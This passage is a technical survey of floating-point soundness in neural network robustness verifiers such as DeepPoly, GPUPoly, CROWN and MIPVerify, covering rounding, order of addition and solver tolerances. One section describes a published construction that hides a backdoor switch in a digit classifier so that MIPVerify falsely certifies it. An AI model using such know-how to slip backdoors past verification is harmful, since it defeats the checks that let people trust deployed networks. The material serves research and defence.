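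Interval coefficients complicate back-substitution because DeepPoly needs the sign of a coefficient to decide which bound to insert. When two coefficients of 2/3 should cancel, for example, the subtraction gives an interval of about ±6 × 10^-8 around zero, which has no definite sign. Singh and colleagues then stop substituting for that neuron and multiply the interval by the neuron's numeric bounds. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can also tilt the upper line so that it crosses the curve it should stay above, which happens often when the input range is small. DeepPoly checks for this and falls back on a plain interval.

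Outward rounding covers the errors that the verifier makes. Covering those of the deployed network takes something more, and for this DeepZ borrows a technique that Miné published in 2004 for finding floating-point errors in ordinary programs. Szász and colleagues give the rule for addition. To add [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], the verifier computes l₁ + l₂ rounded down and u₁ + u₂ rounded up, then moves each end outwards by a further

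2^-p · max(|l₁|, |u₁|) + 2^-p · max(|l₂|, |u₂|) + m.

Here p is the number of stored significand bits, 52 for 64-bit and 23 for 32-bit numbers, and m is the smallest positive number in the format. The error terms are large enough because, in any rounding mode, one addition has a relative error of at most 2^-p, which is twice the unit roundoff. The absolute error in x + y is then at most 2^-p|x + y|, which is no more than 2^-p(|x| + |y|). The m term allows for numbers so close to zero that relative error is not a useful measure.

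As Szász and colleagues explain, the error terms should allow the verifier to compute in a higher precision than the deployed network, and with any rounding mode, while its bounds still contain the deployed network's results. This works only if p describes the deployed network rather than the verifier. Suppose that a verifier evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in 64-bit arithmetic. With p = 23, each of the large operands widens the interval by about 2 on each side, and the result is roughly [−5, 7]. This contains the 0 that a 32-bit machine computes. With p = 52, the result is an interval about 2 × 10^-8 wide around 1, and the 0 lies far outside it. (Szász and colleagues built one of their test networks around this sum.)

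For ordinary numbers, outward rounding widens the bounds only slightly. In the small network, the last subtraction of DeepZ lowers the bound of 0.25 by 7.5 × 2^-p, because the absolute values of all the coefficients in s₁ and s₂ add up to 7.5. That is 9 × 10^-7 with p = 23 and 2 × 10^-15 with p = 52. Earlier layers also add errors, but these are too small to threaten the proof. The widening becomes a problem when a network has many layers with thousands of products each.

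Singh and colleagues write that DeepZ's outward rounding and error terms account for different rounding modes and for the fact that floating-point addition is not associative. This is a claim of practical soundness for any order of addition, but Szász and colleagues prove that the widening rule does not guarantee it for every sum. For DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic and take their interval operations from Miné, but they describe only outward rounding and do not address the order of addition. They define the bounds as sets of floating-point vectors, which suggests that the claim is about the deployed network. They also use a single set of floating-point numbers throughout, so the claim assumes that the network runs in the verifier's format. RefineZono and RefinePoly start from DeepZ and DeepPoly bounds and then call an external solver, which these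 protections do not cover.

### GPUPoly

GPUPoly computes the same bounds as DeepPoly on a graphics processor. Standard matrix libraries can't be used with interval coefficients, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication. They report that floating-point soundness doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. GPUPoly is still much faster than DeepPoly. It takes 0.27 seconds per image on the digit classifier that took DeepPoly 271 seconds, and both verify the same 428 of 495 images. On an image classifier with about a million neurons, trained to be easy to verify, GPUPoly takes about 35 milliseconds.

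Müller and colleagues claim to cover every order of execution. To support this, they move each term of a sum to the next floating-point number in the unfavourable direction, citing Miné. Murray read GPUPoly's source code to check how it does this. GPUPoly rounds each product to nearest, takes one step outwards in both directions, and adds the result to a sum that rounds outwards. It has no separate error term for the additions. According to a comment in the code, the method assumes that the user evaluates the network with the same precision, with additions in any order. This protection is a build option that is on by default.

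The additions need no error term if the network adds the same numbers in the same order and format, by the same argument as for plain intervals. The disputed part of the claim is that other orders are also safe, which Murray accepts from the authors without checking. The argument also fits interval bounds better than back-substitution, which adds up products of weights from different layers, because the deployed network never computes those sums.

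ERAN's interface always passes 64-bit weights and inputs to GPUPoly. Under the assumption about precision, the resulting proof is therefore about a 64-bit execution of the network, which users could easily miss. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic or less. Murray had to modify the interface to get a proof about a 32-bit execution, and the results were poor. The table shows verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier reports as robust. The permitted change per pixel is between 0.0025 and 0.011, depending on the classifier.

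| Classifier | 64-bit, as shipped | 64-bit analysis, 32-bit error per product | 32-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

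The middle column comes from a version that Murray built to separate two causes of lost proofs. It keeps the verifier's own arithmetic in 64-bit and widens each product by the error of a 32-bit network. On the clothing images, this widening alone loses about two thirds of the proofs, and 32-bit arithmetic in the verifier loses nearly all the rest. The middle column is also too favourable to GPUPoly, because this version accounts for 32-bit errors in the products but not in the additions or in the rounding of the input. For the same reason, it is not a sound verifier for 32-bit networks, and with float16 errors it verifies nothing.

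In 64-bit arithmetic, by contrast, GPUPoly gave the same answer on every test image whether or not Murray included the error terms for products. Murray attributes the 32-bit collapse to the method giving every product its own error allowance, because these allowances multiply through the depth and width of the network. The real 32-bit errors are probably far smaller, as most of them have mixed signs and partly cancel, but a sound bound cannot rely on that cancellation.

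### PyRAT

PyRAT, a verifier from the French public research institute CEA-List, offers interval bounds, several kinds of zonotope and its own version of DeepPoly, and can combine them with branch and bound. Lemesle and colleagues define the network by its real-number operations. PyRAT rounds each operation in the most pessimistic direction, so that the real result always lies between two floating-point numbers. They call this soundness with respect to real arithmetic, which this report calls theoretical soundness. The claim does not cover the deployed network, so it requires no assumptions about that network.

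They add that the sound mode runs only on CPUs and that users can switch it off for speed. The tool's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) claims floating-point soundness without mentioning CPUs. The description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, says "floating-point soundness on CPU".

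PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, running on a machine with a GPU. Its developers write that it uses the GPU for large networks and for branch and bound on ReLU neurons. Any proof it found on the GPU, or on the CPU with the sound mode off, falls outside the claim. A verifier can round outward on a GPU, since NVIDIA's processors have instructions that round up or down, and GPUPoly uses them. But the fastest verifiers rely on the usual matrix libraries, which don't give access to those instructions.

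## CROWN, branch-and-bound and mixed-integer verifiers in ordinary floating point

The verifiers that prove the most properties do not round outwards. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes its bounds with PyTorch's ordinary matrix operations, which round to nearest. Other verifiers pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver and depend on its floating-point arithmetic. The soundness proofs for both kinds assume exact arithmetic. Rounding errors are also more dangerous in these tools because their designs put the most emphasis on completeness.

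### CROWN

CROWN and DeepPoly appeared within a few months of each other and are nearly the same method. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN puts linear lower and upper bounds on each activation function, then works back from the output to the inputs by the same back-substitution as DeepPoly. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the two methods as members of one family.

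For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly. Its lower bound is αx, where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN's original rule sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, so the two methods differ only when u = −l. This happens in the first layer of the small network from earlier, where CROWN's slope of 1 makes the proof fail.

After the last substitution, the bound is a linear function of the inputs, w·x + c. Its minimum over all x within ε of x₀ has a simple formula:

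w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues used this to find the largest ε they could certify, raising ε when the bound was positive and lowering it when it was not. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, this took about a minute on one CPU core.

CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. When the input range includes zero, the upper bounding line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point d, which CROWN finds by binary search. If the search stops at a d that is slightly too large, the line is too shallow and cuts through the curve it should stay above.

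The main difference from DeepPoly in handling rounding is that CROWN's software stores each coefficient as a single floating-point number instead of an outward-rounded interval. The first version used NumPy, and its successors use auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library that applies the same method to almost any network architecture. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the tool's developers Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. It visits the network's operations in the same backward order and takes about as long. Plain coefficients make this speed possible because the verifier can use the same fast GPU routines as ordinary training.

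### α-CROWN

Since every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, a verifier can look for the best one. Xu and colleagues do this by gradient ascent on the final bound, a method now called α-CROWN. An expression from the previous section shows the benefit. With a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs between −1 and 1, let

f = a − 0.5(x₁ + x₂).

Its true minimum is 0. Replacing a with its lower bound α(x₁ + x₂) gives

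f ≥ (α − 0.5)(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2|α − 0.5|.

A slope of 0 or 1 gives −1, which is what DeepPoly gets. A slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0.

Rounding errors in the search for α do not make the bound invalid. If the search stops at 0.4999, the bound is −0.0002, which is valid but slightly worse. Rounding errors can make the bound invalid when the program evaluates it for the chosen α.

α-CROWN also optimises the slopes that it uses to bound the hidden neurons. Tighter hidden bounds make every later ReLU easier to enclose, so the result can be better than that of a linear programming solver, which has to take the hidden bounds as given. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with such a solver.

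### One run of branch and bound

Better slopes are not always enough, because the upper line of a ReLU has no slope to optimise. Branch and bound removes the problem by splitting a ReLU into its two linear pieces. We can illustrate this with the same f, although α-CROWN can already solve it without splitting.

Suppose the verifier starts with a slope of 1. The bound is −1, so f ≥ 0 is undecided. The only ReLU whose input can have either sign is a, so the verifier splits on it and gets two subproblems.

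In the first subproblem, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the ReLU passes its input through, giving a = x₁ + x₂ and f = 0.5(x₁ + x₂). Here f can't be negative, but plain CROWN still minimises it over the whole input square. The minimum is at the corner (−1, −1), which the split has ruled out, so CROWN returns −1 again.

β-CROWN, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixes this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because x₁ + x₂ is not negative here, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only lower f, so

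f ≥ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2|0.5 − β|.

At β = 0 this is the old bound of −1, and at β = 0.5 it is 0, which settles the subproblem.

In the second subproblem, x₁ + x₂ < 0, so a = 0 and f = −0.5(x₁ + x₂). The verifier now adds β(x₁ + x₂), which is negative, and β = 0.5 again gives a bound of 0. Every input belongs to one of the two subproblems, so the verifier reports f ≥ 0 as proved.

For a whole network with many splits, the β-CROWN bound is

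min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x of [(w + Pβ)·x + q·β + c].

The minimum on the left covers only inputs that satisfy the split conditions, while the inner minimum on the right covers the whole input region. The vector β has one multiplier for each split neuron, w and c come from ordinary CROWN, and P and q come from propagating the split conditions back to the inputs. In the first subproblem, w is (0.5, 0.5), P is (−1, −1), and q and c are zero. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the search for β, like the search for α, can stop early.

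If some subproblem remains undecided, the verifier splits another neuron. Once it has split every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, each subproblem is linear and the best β gives its exact minimum. Some splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. The β-CROWN bound then grows without limit, which shows that the subproblem is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty subproblems, so branch and bound that relies on it alone is incomplete. Xu and colleagues had to use a linear programming solver to check for them.

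For problems with few inputs, such as the control problems in the tutorial, α,β-CROWN can halve the input region instead of splitting neurons. Rounding the midpoint does not make this split unsound as long as both halves use the same rounded value.

### Cutting planes

Adding constraints that connect several neurons can also tighten the bounds. In the small network, a + b never exceeds 2, although the separate bounds on the two ReLUs allow it to reach 3. The inequality a + b ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, and adding it removes only combinations of values that the network can't produce.

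*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to the backward pass, each with its own multiplier. These constraints can involve neurons from any layers. To find useful ones, GCP-CROWN runs a commercial-style mixed-integer solver on the CPU, with the solver's branching turned off, while the GPU does the branch and bound. It was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds per problem.

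The cutting planes are therefore only as reliable as the solver's arithmetic. If rounding changed the constraint to a + b ≤ 1.999999, the new constraint would exclude every input with x₁ = 1, where a + b is exactly 2. The bound formula would not expose the mistake, because it accepts any linear constraint.

### Where rounding enters

auto_LiRPA computes every hidden bound l or u in a backward pass that rounds to nearest, so each may be slightly too high or too low. The slope u/(u − l) is also rounded. The program then multiplies and adds thousands of these numbers, and computes the final minimum as another long sum. For a colour image with 3,072 values, under the classical error bound that Murray uses, the 32-bit error in a sum of that length can reach about 0.00018 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. The real error is usually far smaller, but auto_LiRPA makes no allowance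 for numerical error.

MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier from ETH Zurich that also uses constraints on several neurons at once, adds a small constant in certain cases. This helps as long as the rounding errors stay below the constant. But rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation. For example, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision gives 0 instead of 1.

Recent descriptions of α,β-CROWN don't suggest that its treatment of rounding has changed. Li and colleagues present it as a solver for problems over real arithmetic, and their soundness theorem applies to the exact function. The tool's entry in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists "32-bit or 64-bit floating point" as its hardware options. Unlike PyRAT's entry, it contains no claim of soundness under rounding.

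64-bit arithmetic is worth using because its unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller than that of 32-bit arithmetic. But the rounding errors still have no guaranteed limit and can move a bound in the unsafe direction. In a 32-bit run on a recent NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch may also compute convolutions in a reduced-precision mode unless the program turns it off.

### Why completeness raises exposure

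Suppose a property is false by a small amount, so the true minimum of f is −m for some small m > 0. In exact arithmetic the verifier's bound is −m − s, where s is the slack from loose enclosures. The verifier reports a false proof only if rounding errors raise the bound by at least m + s. A large s therefore gives loose methods accidental protection against false proofs, which branch and bound reduces because it is designed to make s small.

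To see the effect in the example above, suppose that the network adds biases of 1, −10^-8 and −1 to f, in that order, on the way to its output. The true minimum is then −10^-8, so the property is false. With a slope of 0 or 1, the bound is about −1 and the verifier returns "unknown", regardless of rounding. With a slope of 0.5, or after one split, the slack is zero and the verdict depends on the computed value of 1 − 10^-8 − 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10^-8 rounds to 1, so the sum is 0 and the verifier reports "proved". In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is correctly negative, but a bias of −10^-17 would cause the same failure.

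A complete verifier has to decide every case, including those where the minimum is arbitrarily close to zero. Unless it computes exactly, it must either return "unknown" near zero, which gives up completeness, or rely on a sign that rounding may have changed, which gives up soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* uses the phrase "sound and nearly complete" for what a solver with directed rounding could offer.

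According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically first runs an attack to search for a counterexample, then tries one pass of bound propagation, and branches only if both are inconclusive. The attack settles many clearly false properties, and the single pass settles the clearly true ones. Branch and bound therefore handles the difficult cases, which include properties that are true or false by a narrow margin and many that are true by a wide margin but hard to bound.

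Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN results show how many more proofs tighter bounds can give. The first two columns show verified robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset. The last column shows an upper bound on that accuracy, based on the counterexamples an attack found.

| Network | CROWN or DeepPoly | β-CROWN with branching | Upper limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 16.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
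| Digits, small convolutional network | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Digits, large convolutional network | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Colour photographs, large convolutional network | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Colour photographs, residual network | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On the small convolutional digit network, more than half of the images have a proof only because of the tighter bounds, and just 0.5 percent remain undecided. Most of those proofs are probably correct. But a method that leaves so few cases undecided has little room to be wrong safely. (For the small fully connected networks, such as the one in the first row, a mixed-integer solver also computed some of the hidden bounds, so those proofs depend on its arithmetic too.)

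The number of subproblems also matters because a proof needs a valid bound for every subproblem at the end of the search, and one invalid bound can hide a counterexample. On one classifier of colour photographs, β-CROWN's faster version examined an average of about 208,000 branches per property. Optimising α and β can slightly increase the risk of an invalid bound if the program keeps the highest bound from many gradient steps, since this favours steps where rounding errors raised the bound.

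The multipliers β have no upper limit either. A large multiplier adds large terms that should nearly cancel, and rounding can lose the small remainder, just as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1 in single precision. In principle, this error could make a subproblem that contains a few inputs look empty.

For ordinary weights, this usually matters only when m + s is tiny. α,β-CROWN also searches the subproblems for counterexamples as it runs, so it may find one before an incorrect bound rules it out.

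### Mixed-integer verifiers

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU network exactly. For a ReLU with input x, output y and input range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

The second and fourth constraints force y = x when z = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when z = 0. The solver can then search for an input that changes the label, and if none exists the network is robust. This search also uses branch and bound. The solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and splits on a z that isn't a whole number.

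MIPVerify, the verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), made this practical for a network with more than 100,000 units. Much of the gain came from tightening the bounds l and u before the main search. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) reports that MIPVerify tightens them first with interval arithmetic, then with linear programs, and finally with mixed-integer programs that it stops early. If MIPVerify finds that a neuron's input is never positive, it replaces the neuron with a constant zero.

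These early steps also depend on floating-point arithmetic. If the computed u is slightly too small, the constraint y ≤ uz excludes some inputs the network can receive. If u should be slightly positive but comes out as zero, the verifier drops the neuron from the problem. With ordinary weights the effect on the output is tiny, but large weights in a later layer can magnify it.

ERAN's RefineZono and RefinePoly have a similar weakness. They use a solver to tighten bounds on neurons and then continue with the tightened bounds. If the solver returns a wrong bound, outward rounding in later steps can't repair it.

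Solvers also use tolerances, because constraints may not hold exactly in floating point. By default Gurobi, a commercial solver that many of these tools use, accepts constraint violations of up to 10^-6 and treats a variable within 10^-5 of a whole number as whole. Suppose a ReLU's output y is constrained by y ≤ uz, where z should be 0 when the ReLU is off. If u is 1,000, a z of 10^-5 counts as zero but allows y to reach 0.01.

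These feasibility tolerances allow solutions that should be forbidden, so they directly produce false counterexamples, which can be exposed by running the network on them. The optimality tolerance is more dangerous for proofs. A solver gets its lower bound on f from a second linear program, the dual, and Gurobi by default accepts a dual solution that violates its conditions by up to 10^-6. If the variables have large ranges, even a small violation can put the reported bound above the true minimum. Rounding in the solver's simplifications and cutting planes can have the same effect, and no tolerance setting limits it.

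Recent work still depends on these solvers. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. It uses Gurobi for the subproblems that its own method can't settle, and the paper describes Gurobi as the standard choice for complete verification. Replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made verification about ten times slower on the smallest network. The paper's soundness result requires a sound solver, which is a reasonable assumption in theory, but Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee soundness. α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks and needs a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks.

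Jia and Rinard suggest replacing the floating-point solver with one that uses exact rational arithmetic or rounds in the safe direction. Neither is enough if the program that generates the constraints has already rounded l, u or the weights unsafely. An exact solver's proof would also apply only to a network computed exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that computes networks this way.

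### The network that fooled MIPVerify

Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that a solver's rounding errors could produce a completely wrong answer. They built a very small classifier around a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, but with larger numbers, so that 64-bit arithmetic could lose the 1. They asked MIPVerify whether any permitted input would change the label. The correct answer was yes, both for the real-number model and for the network as they ran it, which added the 1 last and so didn't lose it.

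MIPVerify answered no for all 8,500 parameter combinations tested, with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK). This was a failure of theoretical soundness, since the verifier was wrong about the real-number model. The network and the solver used the same number format but did the additions in different orders. A commercial solver's order depends on internal methods that its users can't see or easily control.

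They also added the construction to an existing digit classifier as a hidden switch that changed the label whenever one corner pixel was slightly bright. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, MIPVerify reported an error of 4.38 percent for both the original and the altered classifier, but the altered classifier's true error was 100 percent.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 percent, but the large numbers no longer cancelled exactly. The change permanently disabled the switch in about half of the cases. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify with Gurobi detected it on 98.3 percent of the test images. The defence works against this construction, but they expected other constructions to be possible.

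The construction needed enormous weights, or enormous products of weights, that training is very unlikely to produce by chance, so it is weak evidence of how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary networks. Zombori and colleagues concluded more generally that a reliable verifier has to cover every order of addition the deployed network might use.

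## Why bounds computed in one order of addition can miss another

Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding, which turns each rounding error into a slightly wider interval, is not enough for a verifier that has to cover every order of addition. An interval computed in one order contains the result for that order, but it can miss the result for another, even with the extra error terms that DeepZ takes from Miné. Their five propositions, numbered 6.1 to 6.5, rely on sums of three to ten numbers, so a reader can check them by hand.

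### Why a sum of constants is enough

The propositions concern the function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where each input is a known floating-point number instead of a range. Every neuron computes a sum, and some of its terms can be constant over a whole input region. For example, a neuron with zero weights and a bias of 1 outputs 1 for every image, and the next layer can multiply that 1 by any weight. A verifier that fails on sums of constants therefore fails on some networks.

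The differences between bounding methods also disappear for constants. The linear bounds of DeepPoly and CROWN help when the same input appears in several places, as in x − x. In a sum of unrelated constants nothing cancels, so back-substitution just returns the formula x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The verifier still has to evaluate that formula in some order, and with outward rounding it gets the same interval as the simplest method. DeepZ's affine forms likewise reduce to constant intervals. CROWN's software offers even less protection because it does not round outwards.

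Let r(x; E, o) be the result that deployment environment E produces with expression tree o. We omit the weights θ because a plain sum has none. L_r is the smallest result over all trees that E allows, and U_r is the largest. A practically sound interval must contain both.

### The order the verifier uses

Proposition 6.1 says that an interval evaluated along a tree o contains the exact sum and also the floating-point result for o. The proof, outlined earlier, works upwards from the leaves, where each interval is a single number. Take a fork where the machine adds x and y, and suppose that x lies in [x_l, x_u] and y in [y_l, y_u]. Write ⊕ for addition in the machine's rounding mode, and +↓ and +↑ for addition rounded down and up. Then

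x_l +↓ y_l ≤ x_l ⊕ y_l ≤ x ⊕ y ≤ x_u ⊕ y_u ≤ x_u +↑ y_u.

The outer two inequalities hold because no rounding mode gives a smaller result than rounding down or a larger one than rounding up, and the inner two hold because rounding preserves order. The ends of the chain are the endpoints of the verifier's new interval. If ⊕ is replaced by exact addition, the same chain shows that the interval contains the exact sum.

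So if o is the tree with the smallest result, the interval's lower end is at most L_r, and if o is the tree with the largest result, the upper end is at least U_r. Two interval evaluations would therefore give practical soundness for a sum if the verifier could identify those two trees.

### A different order

An interval computed with an arbitrary tree can miss L_r or U_r (Proposition 6.2). The example uses ω, the threshold introduced earlier, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows to 2 at ω, so ω + 1 rounds to ω under the default rounding mode.

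Suppose the verifier evaluates (1 + 1) + ω. Both additions are exact, because the format can represent 2 and ω + 2. Outward rounding has nothing to round, and the interval is [ω + 2, ω + 2]. A machine that evaluates (ω + 1) + 1 loses the 1 twice and gets ω, which lies outside. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the results of both orders for 64-bit arithmetic:

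| Order of addition | Result, rounding to nearest | Interval, rounding outwards |
|---|---|---|
| (ω + 1) + 1 | ω | [ω, ω + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + ω | ω + 2 | [ω + 2, ω + 2] |

The more accurate order of addition gives the narrower interval, so its interval misses the result of the less accurate order. The interval for the less accurate order covers both results.

A miss like this can produce a false proof. Suppose the network next subtracts ω and then 1. The verifier gets exactly 1 and reports that the output is never negative, but the machine that started with ω gets −1.

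Rounding towards zero or down gives the same failure as rounding to nearest. On a machine that always rounds up, (ω + 1) + 1 becomes ω + 4, which exceeds the verifier's upper bound of ω + 2. Sums on such a machine are never below the exact value, but Szász and colleagues point out that this keeps lower bounds safe only for plain sums. If the next layer multiplies by −1, the machine gets −ω − 4 while the verifier's interval is [−ω − 2, −ω − 2], so the lower bound is wrong.

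### Sorting the numbers first

In this example, starting with the largest number gives the lowest result, because each small number is lost when added to ω. In general, however, a verifier cannot reliably find L_r by adding the numbers from largest to smallest, whether it sorts them by value or by absolute value (Proposition 6.3).

For rounding to nearest, the counterexample is the sum of ω and three copies of 1.25. From largest to smallest, the steps are:

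- ω + 1.25 rounds to ω + 2, which is 0.75 away, while ω is 1.25 away.
- ω + 2 + 1.25 rounds to ω + 4 for the same reason.
- ω + 4 + 1.25 rounds to ω + 6.

Added from smallest to largest, the three copies of 1.25 sum to exactly 3.75, and ω + 3.75 rounds to ω + 4. The two remaining groupings also give ω + 4, so this is L_r. Adding the copies to ω one at a time rounds each 1.25 up to 2, so sorting from largest to smallest gives the highest result here instead of the lowest.

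This example shows that sorting picks the wrong tree, but not that the resulting interval is wrong. With outward rounding, adding from largest to smallest gives [ω, ω + 6], which contains ω + 4. The interval does miss a result in the example that Szász and colleagues use for rounding down and towards zero, which adds ω − 1, 3 and 2. From largest to smallest, both additions are exact and the interval is [ω + 4, ω + 4]. Adding the 2 before the 3 gives ω + 1, which rounds down to ω, and then ω + 3, which rounds down to ω + 2, outside the interval.

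If we replace the 3 with a 5, the example also works for rounding to nearest. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest gives exactly ω + 6. Adding the 2 before the 5 gives ω + 1, which rounds to ω. Adding the 5 then gives ω + 5, which is midway between ω + 4 and ω + 6 and rounds to ω + 4 because its last binary digit is 0. So a verifier that sorts the numbers and rounds outwards can still report a lower bound that is too high.

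### Miné's error terms

DeepZ widens each interval further with error terms proportional to the numbers being added. The wider intervals contain the old ones, so everything that Proposition 6.1 guarantees still holds (Proposition 6.4). The first counterexample also no longer works, because the error term for ω in (1 + 1) + ω is 2, which lowers the bound from ω + 2 to about ω.

By Proposition 6.5, the gap remains, and the proof uses more small numbers. Suppose the terms are ω and nine 1s. A machine that starts with ω loses each 1 to rounding and gets ω. The verifier adds the 1s first and gets an interval very close to 9. Adding ω and rounding down gives a lower end of ω + 8, and the error term for ω reduces this to ω + 6. Even if the verifier rounds down after subtracting each of the remaining tiny error terms, losing 2 each time, the lower end is still ω + 2, so the interval does not contain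 ω.

The upper bound can fail in the same way. If a machine starts with ω and adds nine copies of 1.1 one at a time, rounding makes each addition increase the sum by 2, so the result is ω + 18. The verifier's upper bound is at most ω + 16.

The widening fails because it accounts only for rounding errors in the verifier's tree. That tree has one addition involving ω, so the widening allows for the rounding error of one such addition, but the machine's tree has nine. With a thousand 1s, the machine would still get ω, and the verifier's lower bound would be more than 900 too high.

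Miné's original paper, *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, translates a floating-point expression in a program into a linear form over the real numbers with interval coefficients. The expression specifies how its additions are grouped, so a program analysis needs error terms only for that grouping. But a neural network library may group the additions differently each time it runs.

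The same ten numbers are a counterexample to the claim by Müller and colleagues that GPUPoly covers every order of execution. To compute a lower bound in 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly moves each term down to the next floating-point number, so each 1 becomes 1 − 2^-24 and ω becomes ω − 1. If the verifier then adds the 1s first and rounds down throughout, it gets a lower bound of ω + 6. A machine that starts with ω gets ω, which is below that bound.

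### Finding the extreme order

By Proposition 6.1, a verifier could get sound bounds for a sum by finding the trees that give L_r and U_r. Trying every tree is infeasible for a neuron with hundreds of inputs. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, in which case no algorithm could do it efficiently for every sum unless P = NP. They cite a related result from Kao and Wang's *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* (2000).

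Kao and Wang look for the most accurate order. They define a tree's worst-case error as the unit roundoff times the sum of the absolute values of all its partial sums, ignoring products of several rounding errors. For (1 + 1) + ω the partial sums are 2 and ω + 2, and for (ω + 1) + 1 they are ω + 1 and ω + 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case errors are therefore about 1 and 2. (The actual errors are 0 and 2.)

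Kao and Wang prove that finding the addition tree with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. They start from the known hard problem of deciding whether 3m numbers can be split into m groups of three with equal sums. To turn this into a summation problem, they add m copies each of a large negative number and a small positive one, chosen so that a group with the right sum cancels to exactly zero. Groups that cancel add nothing to the worst-case error of the remaining additions, so the tree with the smallest worst-case error shows whether the grouping exists.

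This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't settle it, because a verifier needs the order that gives the lowest or highest actual result. Kao and Wang's measure adds up the possible sizes of the errors and ignores their direction, which matters for L_r, as the three copies of 1.25 show.

The two problems also seem to differ in which cases are easy. Kao and Wang's problem can be solved efficiently when all the numbers have the same sign, using the method that builds Huffman codes. But the counterexamples to sorting contain only positive numbers, so sums of one sign are not obviously easy for a verifier. For n numbers of mixed sign, Kao and Wang give a fast algorithm whose worst-case error is at most 2(⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 1) times the smallest possible, or 22 times for a thousand numbers. This helps a programmer who wants an accurate sum, but it doesn't give a verifier a bound on what another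 machine might compute.

### How far the propositions reach

Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out an efficient way to find L_r and U_r exactly for every sum. A verifier can use any number below L_r as a lower bound. For the sum of ω and nine 1s, the any-order error bound that Murray uses allows an error of about 10, while the largest actual error is 9. So the propositions show that tight intervals from one convenient order do not provide practical soundness, not that practical soundness is impossible.

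Propositions 6.2, 6.3 and 6.5 each state that at least one bad sum exists, but give no estimate of how often such sums occur in trained networks. The numbers don't have to be large. Dividing those in the first example by ω, a power of two, doesn't change how anything rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic they become 1, 2^-24 and 2^-24, which could easily occur in an ordinary network. The verifier's interval then misses the machine's result by about 10^-7. A miss that small affects a proof only if the margin is equally small or later layers magnify the difference, and bounds over a whole input region are usually loose by much more than that.

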